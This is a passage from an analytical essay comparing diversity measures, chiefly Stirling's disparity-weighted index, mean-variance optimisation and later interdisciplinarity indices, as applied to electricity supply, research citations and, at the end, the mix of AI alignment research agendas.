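In a University of Sussex thesis, Sharp (2023) studied carbon capture and the diversity of British electricity up to 2050. She found that policy papers were using the word "diversity" more often, but that there was relatively little research on what it meant or how to measure it. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, has used variety, balance and disparity to discuss energy markets in the United States and Canada. It sees diversity as a buffer against prices that forecasters have repeatedly failed to predict.

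Skea (2010), in *Valuing diversity in energy supply*, turned the trade-off into a possible market incentive. If all technologies are equally disparate, the appropriate incentive is a levy on market share, much like the concentration charge that Grubb and colleagues suggested. If some technologies are more alike than others, the levy needs adjusting.

Stirling's formula suggests one way to make that adjustment. Each option pays δ multiplied by the sum of its own share and the shares of similar options, with each of those shares multiplied by 1 minus the disparity. Suppose coal, gas and wind each supply a third of the electricity and δ is £10 per megawatt-hour. Coal pays

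£10 × (1/3 + 0.8 × 1/3) = £6

per megawatt-hour. Gas pays the same, and wind pays £3.33. With this levy, a competitive market would have an incentive to choose the portfolio that maximises Σ rp + δD, provided that the performance scores match what companies earn.

This version also removes the reward for relabelling. If the coal industry divides its plants into two identical categories, each half still pays £6, because it pays in full for the other half's share. However, the regulator would have to impose a single set of disparities on every company, and the experts in Britain and Japan disagreed about how different the options were.

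## Judged diversity compared with mean-variance optimisation

Mean-variance optimisation also shows how much performance a planner must give up for a wider spread of options. Under this method, two options differ to the extent that their results do not move together. By the mid-1990s, consultants and researchers had used this idea to assess the diversity of electricity supply, forests and crops. In 1998, Stirling argued that covariance was a poor measure of difference for his purposes.

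### Stirling's objections to covariance

Mean-variance optimisation needs probabilities to calculate covariances, so Stirling says that it treats ignorance as if it were risk. An analyst must take the probabilities from past records or from scenarios. Past records help only if the future resembles the past, and scenarios help only if experts thought of the right ones. Stirling calls this reliance on probabilities "somewhat self-defeating", because planners want diversity most when neither condition holds.

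He also complains that such studies concentrate on quantities with good data, such as cost. He borrows the energy researcher John Holdren's warning against confusing "things that are countable and things that count".

A study of Scotland shows how this can happen. In *The Role of Wind Generation in Enhancing Scotland's Energy Diversity and Security*, Awerbuch, Jansen and Beurskens (2009) measured risk as the year-to-year variability of generating costs. The grid company's projected mix for 2010 cost £45.10 per megawatt-hour and had a risk of 4 per cent. They found another mix with the same cost and a risk of 3.3 per cent, which had less gas and raised onshore wind from 23 to 31 per cent. Their figures for existing nuclear plants left out the risks of decommissioning and waste disposal. This probably had little effect on their results, because they held nuclear power at 26 per cent in every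 mix. If the nuclear share could vary, the same omission would make nuclear power look safer than it is.

The complaint is about how analysts use the method, since they can estimate a covariance even for a risk that lacks good data. Berger, Awerbuch and Haas (2003) had no records of maintenance or construction costs for their earlier study of the European Union's electricity mix, *Versorgungssicherheit und Diversifizierung der Energieversorgung in der EU*, so they used figures from financial markets as stand-ins, which they admitted were "to some extent arbitrary". Mean-variance studies already include some guesswork in practice.

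### Past surprises and future ones

Berger and colleagues also printed objections that Stirling had sent them in 2002. He wrote that an analysis of fuel prices leaves out interruptions caused by terrorism, natural disasters, engineering faults and regulators.

They replied that past prices already include the effects of countless surprises, such as wars and unrest in oil-producing countries, and that future events will be similar, though not identical. They thought it reasonable to assume that three decades of wars and decisions by the oil cartel OPEC covered what planners should expect. They conceded that a radically new technology or a restructured market could change the pattern.

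This is a fair reply for fuel prices, but their own data fall short of it. Their final estimates of how fuel costs vary use annual figures from 1989 to 2000, which leaves out both oil shocks of the 1970s. If an event that would stop two kinds of plant together happens once every fifty years on average, a twelve-year record has a 78 per cent chance of missing it.

Estimates from short records can also vary greatly with the period covered. Correlation is covariance divided by the two options' standard deviations (the square roots of their variances), so it lies between −1 and 1. Berger and colleagues report that the correlation between American coal and gas costs was 0.9 over 25 years, but −0.4 from 1990 to 1999. The table shows what each correlation would mean for a planner who replaces half of an all-gas system, if both options have the same variance. The last row is for an invented option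 whose costs are unrelated to those of gas.

| Replacement for half the gas | Correlation with gas | Variance left, as a share of the all-gas variance |
|---|---|---|
| Coal, using the 25-year record | 0.9 | 95% |
| Coal, using 1990 to 1999 | −0.4 | 30% |
| Unrelated option | 0 | 50% |

Coal is almost useless as a hedge against gas on the longer record, but on the shorter one it is a better hedge than an option unrelated to gas. A planner could defend using either period, since the longer one has more data and the shorter one is more recent.

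The European study's main finding was more robust than this suggests. Adding wind to the mix often reduced risk at no extra cost, even when the researchers changed their estimates considerably. This result depends mostly on wind farms having no fuel bill, which planners can know without a price record. Stirling wants planners to consider this kind of difference between technologies.

### How close the two formulas are

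Suppose every option has the same variance, σ², and let the disparity between two options be 1 minus their correlation, ρ. The variance of the portfolio is

V = σ²(Σ pᵢ² + 2 Σ ρᵢⱼpᵢpⱼ)

where the second sum counts each pair once. The shares add up to one, so the square of their total is also one:

Σ pᵢ² + 2 Σ pᵢpⱼ = 1

Using this to replace Σ pᵢ² gives

V = σ²(1 − 2 Σ (1 − ρᵢⱼ)pᵢpⱼ) = σ²(1 − 2D)

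A portfolio with a higher D therefore has a lower variance. The gas and nuclear plants in the first example each had a variance of 100. If their good years are unrelated, their disparity is 1 and an even split has a D of 0.25. The formula then gives a variance of 100 × (1 − 0.5) = 50, as before.

A common way to choose a mean-variance portfolio is to maximise the expected result minus half of λ times the variance, where λ measures the investor's aversion to risk. Substituting the new expression for V gives

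Σ rp − (λ/2)V = Σ rp + λσ²D − λσ²/2

The last term is the same for every portfolio, so it does not affect the choice. The other terms are Stirling's objective with δ = λσ². In the earlier example with coal, gas and wind, the planner therefore makes the same choices as an investor who thinks the correlation is 0.8 between coal and gas and 0 between wind and either of the others. If σ² were 100 and λ were 0.1, the investor would choose the portfolio given earlier for δ = 10.

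Skea described the trade-off between cost and diversity as analogous to portfolio theory. Under these assumptions, the two calculations are the same.

The result also helps to interpret δ, which is higher for people who dislike risk more and, as Stirling suggested, for options whose results are less certain. But δ also depends on how the planner scales the distances. Giving the most different pair a disparity of 1 amounts to assuming that their results are uncorrelated. If their correlation is really 0.5, and the other disparities are too large in the same proportion, δ should be halved.

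### When variances differ

If the options have different variances, the disparity has to be the variance of the difference between their results:

dᵢⱼ = σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2Cᵢⱼ

where C is their covariance. The variance of the portfolio is then

V = Σ σᵢ²pᵢ − D

and the investor's objective is

Σ (rᵢ − λσᵢ²/2)pᵢ + (λ/2)D

Each performance score now includes a deduction for the option's own variance, and δ is λ/2.

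The deduction matters for intermediate options, which tend to drop out of Stirling's portfolios. Suppose two options have unrelated results, each with a variance of 100, and a third always earns the average of the two. If a planner moves equal amounts of share from the first two to the third, the portfolio's result stays the same every year. Mean-variance optimisation therefore gives both portfolios the same score, but D falls. In the full formula, the third option's lower variance of 50 exactly offsets the fall in D. A planner who uses Stirling's objective without the deduction will drop the third option for no good reason.

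This disparity is an average of squared gaps between results, so it behaves like the squared distances that Yoshizawa and colleagues used in Britain and Japan rather than the straight-line distances in Stirling's 2007 paper.

The methods also converge in a global energy model. Grubler and Fuss (2012), in *Technology Portfolios*, describe work by Krey and Riahi in which a planner pays extra to reduce the risks from uncertain technology costs and carbon prices. As the planner's willingness to pay rose from nothing to 5 per cent of the system's total cost, the Stirling index of the energy mix in 2050 rose too. Paying about 1 per cent cut the risk of extremely high costs by more than half. But Krey and Riahi had specified a probability distribution for every uncertainty, so the model could not show how a diverse mix would perform if something happened that they had not included.

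The methods differ mainly in where their inputs come from and what people take them to mean. In mean-variance studies, correlations usually come from records and describe how results vary together. Stirling's disparities come from someone's judgement of how the options' features differ, and they can also serve purposes unrelated to variance. For example, a country might keep a second technology to avoid lock-in, even if the two technologies' costs rise and fall together.

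### The assumption that different options fail separately

The algebra is a problem for Stirling when diversity is meant to hedge against surprise. Diversity helps only if the surprise leaves some of the options intact. A planner who relies on the difference between coal and wind assumes that whatever stops the coal plants will probably leave the wind farms running. This is a judgement about joint failure, which a covariance is also supposed to measure.

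The assumption can be wrong in both directions. A nuclear reactor and a hydroelectric dam have little engineering in common, but a long drought can empty the reservoir and leave the reactor short of cooling water. Markets also connect unlike technologies. Where electricity prices follow gas prices closely, as Roques and colleagues found in Britain, a fall in the price of gas reduces the income of nuclear plants and wind farms that sell at the market price, even though neither burns gas.

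Identical options, however, can fail separately. If two gas turbines of the same design each break down one day in ten, independently of each other, both are out of action only one day in a hundred. The second turbine is valuable, but it adds nothing to D. Setting their disparity to zero amounts to assuming that whatever stops one turbine also stops the other.

Stirling's best reply is that a rough judgement of difference may still be more reliable than an estimated covariance. An engineer can check today whether two plants use the same fuel or the same port, while estimating their covariance takes years of results.

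Whether judgement can match a measured correlation depends on the length of the record. If the true correlation between two plants' costs is 0.6, an estimate from twelve independent annual observations has a standard error, or typical miss, of about 0.19. A planner who inspects the plants and guesses 0.8 is off by 0.2, about the same. With 120 monthly observations the standard error falls to 0.06, so the estimate is much better than her guess, as long as the correlation is stable. Rough judgement therefore does better than data for new technologies and rare events, but worse for fuels traded daily.

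Judgements also contain errors, and these do not shrink over time unless somebody tests whether similar options fail together more often than dissimilar ones. None of the energy applications described earlier included such a test, and no published study seems to include one.

Lesbirel used portfolio theory to study Japan's energy imports from 1970 to 1999. He found that spreading purchases across sources seemed to have reduced the risks specific to each, and that changes in the oil market had reduced the risks common to all of them. This is some evidence that diversification works, but he measured risk from the import record, so the study does not show that anyone could have picked the right sources by judging how different they were.

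Without such a test, planners can at least choose attributes that are plausibly connected to joint failure. Dependence on the same pipeline clearly qualifies. Political popularity, one of the disparity attributes in Stirling's 1998 illustration, needs more justification, for example that one change of government could end support for several technologies.

### Equal shares against optimised portfolios

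Stock market research shows that estimated inputs can badly mislead an optimiser, even with far better records than energy planners have. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 models for choosing a portfolio with the rule of giving each of N assets a share of 1/N. According to their 2006 draft, *1/N*, a rabbi recommended an equal split in about the fourth century, advising people to keep a third of their wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third ready to hand.

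"Optimal Versus Naive Diversification" tested 14 portfolio models against equal shares, using seven sets of monthly returns. Each month, a model estimated its inputs from the previous 120 months and chose a portfolio, and the paper measured that portfolio's return in the following month. It compared the models on three measures: the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a riskless asset, divided by the standard deviation; the amount of trading required; and the riskless return that an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio. None of the models was consistently better than equal shares.

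An investor who knew the means and covariances of returns for a set of American stock market sectors in advance could have used optimisation to get a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38, compared with 0.19 for equal shares. Errors in estimating those inputs eliminated this advantage. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that basic mean-variance optimisation would need more than 3,000 months of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months (500 years) with 50 assets.

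An example in the draft shows how a small error can have such large effects. Two assets both have an expected return of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio is an even split. If the investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9 per cent, the optimiser would put 635 per cent of her wealth in it and −535 per cent in the other. The negative share means she would borrow the second asset and sell it to buy more of the first.

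Tiny changes in the expected returns or covariances can produce a very different mean-variance portfolio. Torrente and Uberti report that researchers have identified this instability as the main reason why these portfolios perform poorly in practice.

These findings give Stirling's method only limited support. DeMiguel and colleagues concluded that errors in expected returns did much more damage than errors in covariances. Stirling's method replaces the covariances but still needs a performance score for each option, which plays the same role as an expected return. If a planner overrates an option, the formula will give it too large a share.

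Estimated covariances also did fairly well when the models used them alone. The best Sharpe ratios came from a model that ignored expected returns, ruled out negative shares and minimised the variance, though it was not significantly better than equal shares in any of the seven datasets. If all the assets had the same variance, this model would choose the portfolio with the highest D, using disparities calculated from past correlations. Ten years of monthly data therefore seem to give usable covariances for company stocks, but no power station has a comparable record.

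Models that tried to allow for estimation error did much worse in the stock market when they permitted negative shares. A country cannot have a negative share of coal power, so some of their poor performance could not occur in electricity.

Equal shares are also weak evidence for disparity in particular. The rule uses variety and balance but ignores how different the assets are, so it has the same relabelling problem as the Shannon index. Much of the good sense in the rabbi's advice comes from his choice of land, merchandise and ready money, which are very different assets. Someone who put a third of their wealth into each of three neighbouring fields would also be following the rule.

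DeMiguel and colleagues use equal shares only as a benchmark and do not recommend them. They expect optimisation to do better when there are few assets, a long record and a large gap between the best portfolio and an equal one. The finance researcher Li says their result led to a series of attempts to build better mean-variance strategies. Others openly resisted the result, for example in a 2010 *Financial Analysts Journal* article titled "In Defense of Optimization: The Fallacy of 1/N". According to Benefits Canada, a trade publication that cites the article, equal shares fail to use essential knowledge about investments, and basic tools and reasonable intuition can achieve a good deal.

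Stirling could accept that argument. A planner who knows that coal and gas plants are alike, and that wind farms are different, has a reason to depart from equal thirds even without a price record. But the stock market results suggest she should do so cautiously, especially when her reason is that one option seems to perform slightly better.

### Combining the two methods

Stirling and Awerbuch were on opposite sides of the 2002 exchange, but they later worked with two researchers from the Energy Research Centre of the Netherlands to write *Portfolio and diversity analysis of energy technologies* (Jansen, Beurskens and colleagues, 2005) and a book chapter, *Full-spectrum portfolio and diversity analysis of energy technologies* (Stirling, Awerbuch and colleagues).

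One of the Dutch researchers had already tried a simpler approach. Jansen, van Arkel and Boots (2004), in *Designing indicators of long-term energy supply security*, found Stirling's work on ignorance inspiring, but kept the Shannon index because including disparity "remains cumbersome". They then allowed for some of the ways supplies can fail by adjusting the index for dependence on imports, the political stability of the exporting regions and how quickly those regions were using up their reserves.

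The algebra above suggests how a fuller combination could work. Suppose results vary for two unrelated reasons: price movements, which have a record, and surprises, which do not. The variances then add up. If Vₘ is the variance from price movements, and surprises would affect each option with the same variance, σₛ², the total is

V = Vₘ + σₛ²(1 − 2D)

and the planner maximises

Σ rp − (λ/2)Vₘ + λσₛ²D

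An analyst can use price records for the second term and judged disparities for the third. Setting σₛ² to zero leaves only mean-variance optimisation, while leaving out Vₘ gives Stirling's objective. The analyst cannot estimate σₛ² from any record, so she would have to try several values and see how the portfolio changes.

She also has to avoid counting the same protection twice. If coal and wind differ mainly because only coal has fuel costs, the price record already includes part of the benefit of holding both. The disparity should then cover only what the record leaves out, such as strikes or a ban on coal.

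Judged disparities could also supplement a short price record. Some of the models that DeMiguel and colleagues tested pull each asset's estimated return towards a common value, which reduces the effect of flukes in the data. A planner could similarly pull each estimated correlation towards the one her disparities imply. For coal and gas, a disparity of 0.2 implies a correlation of 0.8, while the American record for the 1990s gives −0.4. If she trusts the two equally, she would use their average, 0.2, and replacing half the gas with coal would leave 60 per cent of the variance. She would give the record more weight as it lengthened. In the stock market, such corrections to expected returns had only modest success, and blending cannot account for a kind of event missing from both the record and her judgement.

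## Shared features and later ways of measuring diversity

Outside energy, D has become a common measure of how interdisciplinary research is. Researchers who study science can calculate shares and disparities from millions of citations instead of interviewing experts, so their work shows how the formula behaves on thousands of real cases.

### Measuring interdisciplinary research

In *Diversity and network coherence as indicators of interdisciplinarity*, Rafols and Meyer (2009) define interdisciplinary research as research that integrates different bodies of knowledge. They treat disciplines as the options, and a discipline's share is the fraction of an article's sources that belong to it. Two disciplines are similar if they cite the same disciplines in similar proportions, and the disparity between them is 1 minus this similarity.

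The formula suits new fields, which often get new labels. By one measure, the category "nanoscience and nanotechnology" is only 0.04 away from general materials science, which is 0.19 away from applied physics. Adding the new category therefore barely changes the diversity of a set of articles. The formula does not correct for the opposite mistake, in which a single category covers fields that are really distinct.

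Rafols and Meyer tried the measure on twelve articles about molecular motors, proteins that produce movement in cells. They also measured coherence, the extent to which an article's references cite the same sources. Two of the articles had the same diversity, but one was nearly five times as coherent as the other. The less coherent article came from a collaboration between laboratories with largely separate literatures, while the other came from an established speciality that already mixed several disciplines. D measures how different the sources are, but not whether anyone had combined them before.

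The two articles with the highest diversity came from a group that had not seemed unusually interdisciplinary in interviews. This led Rafols and Meyer to doubt the measure's reliability, and they suspected that the journal categories were too coarse for single articles.

The measure remains popular. *Scientific tools and Innovation* (2026) uses it to study research from large scientific facilities, and *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) uses variety, balance and disparity to organise that field's diversity measures. But *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) uses the Shannon index, on the grounds that it is sufficient for a large-scale comparison.

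### Leydesdorff's objection

Loet Leydesdorff, a researcher in science studies at the University of Amsterdam, used D for years before becoming one of its main critics. One result that bothered him came from a comparison of twenty cities' patents, which rated Rotterdam and Jerusalem as more diverse than Shanghai. In *Diversity and Interdisciplinarity*, Leydesdorff (2018) argued that the formula cannot represent variety, balance and disparity because it has only two factors, one for disparity and one for shares.

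This misdescribes the formula slightly, because D multiplies disparity and shares within each pair before adding the results. But he is right that nobody can recover the three properties from a value of D. An even split between two options that are 1 apart gives a D of 0.25, as does an even split among three options that are each 0.75 apart.

His replacement measures each property separately and multiplies the results:

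DIV = (n/N) × (1 − G) × average disparity

Here n is the number of options in use and N is the number available. G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all shares are equal and close to 1 when one of many options has nearly everything. The average disparity gives every pair of options equal weight, regardless of their shares.

The first version of the index multiplied by the Gini coefficient, G, instead of 1 − G, so it rewarded uneven shares. Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann corrected this in *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals* (2018), but they still cited the uncorrected version's new ranking of cities, with Shanghai first and Rotterdam sixteenth, as an improvement. That ranking is also almost the same as a ranking by variety. Across the twenty cities, the index had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of patent classes in use.

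They then tested the corrected index on the citations of 11,487 journals. With the journals' references, its ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with variety but only 0.02 with disparity. For D, the correlations were −0.03 and 0.69. DIV gives each property its own factor, but disparity hardly affected the ranking in these data.

Leydesdorff and his colleagues preferred DIV partly because its results looked more plausible. DIV ranked *PLOS ONE*, which publishes research from across the sciences, near the top, while D tended to rank engineering journals highly. *PLOS ONE*'s position is weak evidence for DIV, since a journal can publish work from many fields without combining them. Leydesdorff and his colleagues acknowledge that there is no true value of interdisciplinarity to check an index against.

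DIV also performs poorly on the examples that led Stirling to include disparity. The table uses DIV*, which is DIV multiplied by N. The informetrics researcher Ronald Rousseau proposed it in 2019, and Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann accepted it in *Diversity Measurement*. As before, the disparity is 0.2 between any two fossil fuels and 1 between wind and any fossil fuel.

| System | D | DIV* |
|---|---|---|
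| 10% wind, 60% coal, 30% oil | 0.126 | 1.47 |
| 30% wind, 60% coal, 10% oil | 0.222 | 1.47 |
| Equal shares of coal, gas and wind | 0.244 | 2.20 |
| The same, with coal split into identical halves | 0.244 | 1.89 |
| The same, with wind split into identical halves | 0.244 | 2.33 |

DIV* gives the first two systems the same score, although the second has three times as much wind. The score also changes when an analyst relabels identical plants, so the wind industry could raise it by splitting its category. Leydesdorff and colleagues concede that their index loses information because it ignores the shares when averaging disparities. They considered including the shares, but that would count balance twice.

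Rousseau had already gone further than Leydesdorff in criticising D, arguing in 2018 that it does not capture balance at all, since making the shares more even can fail to raise it. He concluded that diversity does not need balance as a component, which fits the earlier finding that no measure can both reward equal shares and ignore relabelling.

*Loet Leydesdorff, interdisciplinarity, and diversity* (2023) adds that the Gini coefficient (G) depends on variety. If one option has 99 per cent, 1 − G is 0.51 when there is one other option, but 0.11 when nine others share the remaining 1 per cent. DIV therefore does not fully separate the properties either.

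Mutz (2022), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, asks whether to add variety, balance and disparity instead of multiplying them, and *Entropy in Science of Science* (2025) describes his additive version. A drawback of a plain sum is that a portfolio of identical options could still score well on variety and balance.

Reporting variety, balance and disparity separately is easier to justify than multiplying them into a new index. In *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?*, Yegros-Yegros, Rafols and D'Este (2015) studied articles in four fields and found that those with more variety in their references tended to be cited more, while those with more balance or disparity tended to be cited less. A single index would have combined these opposing effects. Analysts can avoid this by publishing the three components alongside D.

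### When disparity makes no difference

In *Can Technology Life-Cycles Be Indicated by Diversity in Patent Classifications?*, Leydesdorff (2015) had earlier found a case in which disparity seemed unnecessary. He examined American patents for nine solar-cell materials from 1975 to 2012. For one thin-film material, with 419 patents, D rose and fell in three cycles that roughly matched early American development in the 1980s, competition and collaboration with Europe in the 1990s, and a later commercial phase.

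He then set every disparity to 1 and recalculated. The cycles remained and were even clearer. The other eight materials gave similar results, and he concluded that variety alone produced the cycles. His measure of variety was 1 minus the Herfindahl index, which also includes balance, so the study shows only that shares were enough to explain the pattern.

When the disparities are nearly equal, D is roughly proportional to 1 minus the Herfindahl index. Leydesdorff also used the same disparities for every year, so D could change only when the shares did.

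The result does not carry over to portfolios with very unequal disparities. If every disparity is set to 1, both mixes of wind, coal and oil have a D of 0.27 and no longer differ. Anyone using D can repeat this test to check whether their disparity judgements affect the ranking of portfolios.

### Do the measures agree with one another?

Wang and Schneider (2018), in *Consistency and validity of interdisciplinarity measures*, applied 23 measures, eight of them versions of D, to 224 journal categories, using articles from 2010. They measured how similar two fields are in two common ways, by whether the fields cite the same literature and by how often they cite each other. When they calculated diversity for each article and averaged it by category, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.18.

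This is partly because the second method gave most pairs of fields a distance between 0.95 and 1, so disparity had little effect, as with the solar-cell patents.

Even closely related versions of a diversity measure could rank the same field very differently. Mathematics ranked 221st when Wang and Schneider averaged over individual articles, but 79th when they pooled all the references in the category. The two rankings had an overall correlation of 0.91, so a high correlation across hundreds of cases does not ensure that two versions will give similar ranks in any one of them.

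Many people consider nanoscience highly interdisciplinary, but its rank ranged from 3rd to 209th across the 23 measures. All eight versions of D ranked it between 175th and 207th. The formula could be wrong, but these ranks could also be correct if nanoscience draws mainly on closely related fields. Without an independent standard, there is no way to tell from the data which explanation is right. Wang and Schneider recommend that policy studies stop using the current measures.

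Expert judgement could provide such a standard, but no study seems to have systematically compared D with experts' scores. A test of polarisation measures in *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* (2026) shows how such a study might work. Sixty researchers had scored 15 invented distributions from 0 to 100, and the paper compared the resulting ranking with those of several formulas, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are the same. One formula's correlation was 0.89 with its exponent at 0.8, but only 0.52 with the exponent at 1.6.

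Stirling's general formula also has exponents, and his criteria do not determine their values. A similar test could show which values match what experts mean by diversity, but those values might not best protect a portfolio against surprises, because experts can agree and still be wrong about which options will fail together.

### Effective numbers

A value of D is hard to interpret by itself. Converting it into an effective number helps. This is the number of equally common and wholly different options that would be just as diverse. The conversion requires a distance scale that runs from 0 for identical options to 1 for wholly different ones.

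With n wholly different options, there are (n² − n)/2 pairs, and each product of two equal shares is 1/n². This gives

D = (n² − n)/(2n²) = (1 − 1/n)/2

and solving for n gives

n = 1/(1 − 2D)

With equal shares of coal, gas and wind, D is 0.244 and the effective number is 1.96. The three options count as about two because coal and gas are so similar.

| Portfolio | D | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
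| All coal | 0 | 1 |
| Half coal, half gas | 0.05 | 1.11 |
| Equal shares of coal, gas and wind | 0.244 | 1.96 |
| Half coal, half wind | 0.25 | 2 |
| 25% coal, 25% gas, 50% wind | 0.263 | 2.11 |

The expression 1 − 2D is the average similarity between two units of power drawn at random. If all the options are completely different, it equals the Herfindahl index, and the effective number is the member of Hill's family with a = 2. In 2016 Zhang, Rousseau and Glänzel measured the diversity of journals' references using Leinster and Cobbold's version of that family, which takes similarity into account.

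Effective numbers make ratios meaningful, because combining two wholly different systems of equal size and equal diversity always doubles the effective number. If wind replaces the gas in a system that is half coal and half gas, D increases fivefold, but the effective number rises only from 1.11 to 2.

The conversion also spreads out high values. Zhang and colleagues were responding to a complaint that scores sometimes differed only in the third decimal place. In the test on 11,487 journals, the 25 with the most diverse references scored between 0.909 and 0.942 on the scale that equals 2D, which corresponds to effective numbers from 11 to 17.

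Converting D to an effective number never changes the order of the portfolios, so it cannot correct a bad choice of disparities. In Wang and Schneider's comparison, the converted measure ranked the categories exactly as the corresponding version of D did.

The result also depends on what counts as wholly different. In the electricity example, the disparity of 1 between coal and wind only means no other pair is further apart. If a planner thinks coal and wind are halfway to being wholly different, she should halve all the distances, and equal shares of coal, gas and wind then count as 1.32 options instead of 1.96.

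### What pairwise distances miss

Every measure described so far that includes disparity starts from distances between pairs of options. Van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, shows that these distances can hide an important difference in how options share features. He treats options as words and their features as letters. In both "cat, cup, cod" and "cat, cup, top", every pair of words has one letter in common. All three words in the first set share c, while each pair in the second shares a different letter.

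Van Dam measures similarity as the number of shared letters divided by the number of different letters in the two words. For every pair in both sets, this is 1/5, so the disparity is 4/5. With equal shares,

D = 3 × 4/5 × 1/9 = 4/15

for both sets. Any other measure that uses only shares and these distances will also treat them as equal.

His alternative compares the letters in the whole set with those in a typical word. The first step is to find the effective number of letters in the set, which is e raised to the power of the Shannon index. In "cat, cup, cod", the letter c fills three of the nine places and six other letters fill one each. The Shannon index is 1.83 and the effective number of letters is 6.24. Each word has three letters, so the set is as diverse as

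6.24/3 = 2.08

equally common words with no letters in common. The result for "cat, cup, top" is 1.89, because it has six different letters instead of seven.

Van Dam then splits the result into three factors, one for each of Stirling's properties. For "cat, cup, cod", variety is 3, balance is 1 and disparity is 0.69. The analyst no longer has to choose a formula for the distance between two options, but still has to decide which features to include. Van Dam accepts that the choice of features needs a theoretical justification.

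He tried the method on American census data from 1850 to 2010, with industries as the words and occupations as the letters. The effective number of industries rose from about 10 in 1850 to about 80 in 1960 when he ignored their occupations. Once he took occupations into account, the effective number fell from about 10 to about 4 by 2000, because industries had come to employ more similar kinds of workers.

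Van Dam considers "cat, cup, cod" more diverse because it contains more letters. That makes sense for a region that wants a wide range of skills, but is wrong for someone who wants protection against failure. Suppose each letter stands for something an option depends on, such as a port or a fuel, and has a 10 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others. An option stops working if any of its letters fails.

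| Set | Different letters | D | Van Dam's measure | Chance that all three options stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog, pen | 9 | 1/3 | 3 | 2.0% |
| cat, cup, cod | 7 | 4/15 | 2.08 | 10.6% |
| cat, cup, top | 6 | 4/15 | 1.89 | 5.3% |

The set with a letter common to all three words is twice as likely to fail completely as the set with different shared letters, yet van Dam's measure ranks the set with the common letter higher. Mean-variance optimisation does not distinguish the two sets, because any two words stop together with the same probability in both, which makes the covariances equal.

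A planner can find a shared weakness by listing what each option depends on and removing one item at a time. If the options are words that depend on their letters, removing c leaves no words in "cat, cup, cod", but "cat, cup, top" keeps at least one word whichever letter is removed. The same check works for research bets that share an assumption. It is easy and needs no distances or probabilities, but it reveals only dependencies that somebody has thought to list.

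## Describing alignment research as a set of bets

To measure the diversity of alignment research, a funder needs a list of bets, a share for each one and a set of attributes on which to compare them. The first two are fairly easy to get for electricity, because gas plants and wind farms are easy to tell apart and meters record what each one generates. They are harder to get for research, because people who survey the field divide it in different ways and nothing like a meter records the size of each bet.

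### What counts as one bet

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in an annual series, divides the field into "research agendas". It groups papers that have similar methods or aims, or that come from the same circle of collaborators. The resulting agendas are very uneven. Anthropic's work on circuits, which traces how the parts of a model interact to produce its behaviour, is a coherent programme. "Iterative alignment", which adjusts models by optimising their output, is a very large effort across most of the industry and has no leader.

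Other surveys divide the research differently. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer. In constitutional AI, some of the feedback comes from an AI that follows written principles. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* puts both in one category, while Arb Research lists written principles as a separate agenda. The taxonomy's author warns that it is rough and probably biased towards familiar areas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides research into risk assessment, development and control. These headings are far too broad to be bets, though they may help a government spot a neglected stage.

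Two projects can sensibly be treated as one bet, or as two bets with a small disparity between them, if most discoveries that would ruin one would also ruin the other. When in doubt, a funder should split them, because Stirling's formula can correct for a needless split but not for a category that is too broad.

### Papers, people or money

An approach's share of the portfolio can depend heavily on whether it is measured by outputs or by staff. Arb Research lists 18 outputs under its two agendas for iterative alignment and 18 under unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. But it estimates that iterative alignment occupies the equivalent of more than 500 full-time people "in some sense", against 10 to 50 for unlearning, so iterative alignment is at least ten times larger by staff. Companies probably publish little of their iterative alignment work, since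 much of it goes straight into commercial models.

These staffing estimates are rough. The review website's entry for *Weak-to-strong generalization*, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, gives a range of 2 to 20 people.

Funding figures are harder to find. Arb Research names the funders of many agendas but not the amounts. For unlearning, it lists two foundations (Coefficient Giving and the MacArthur Foundation), government institutes in Britain and Canada, and companies. A total of the grants that foundations publish would leave out most of iterative alignment, which companies fund themselves. Company accounts don't supply the missing figures. Google DeepMind reported spending £1.3 billion in 2024, but that covers the whole laboratory, not just safety, and leaves out most of its computing costs.

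For a funder worried about surprises, researchers' time is probably the best of these measures. Funders can move money to a new agenda within months, but researchers take years to learn how to pursue one. If a favoured approach fails, the field's ability to switch depends on who already understands the alternatives.

### What the field works on

The 2025 review covers the year to 30 November 2025. Arb Research collected more than 2,000 links and kept about 700. The review has 74 agendas, not counting its separate lists for individual companies, and the table adds up the outputs under each agenda.

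| Part of the field | Agendas | Listed outputs | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and controlling current models' behaviour | 25 | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability: studying what happens inside models | 14 | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations, including attempts to make models misbehave | 12 | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8% |
| Alignment among many people and AI systems | 6 | 62 | 8% |
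| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 5 | 25 | 3% |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 3 | 13 | 2% |

The first three groups account for almost four-fifths of the outputs. The two largest agendas are attacks on current models, with 57 outputs, and sparse coding, with 44. Sparse coding breaks a model's internal activity into features people can interpret.

These shares have several weaknesses. The total of 772 counts some outputs more than once, because a paper can belong to two agendas. The review leaves out policy and misuse, and Arb Research says it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", so it probably undercounts early and speculative ideas. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. One reader reported that all three output titles in the entry on their own work were made up, apparently by a language model.

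Some papers could be classified differently. Debate, a technique in which AI systems argue opposing sides of a question, has six outputs, while at least five other papers with "debate" in their titles appear under a different agenda in the table's first group. Moving them would nearly double debate's count, but the first three groups would still dominate.

### Choosing the attributes

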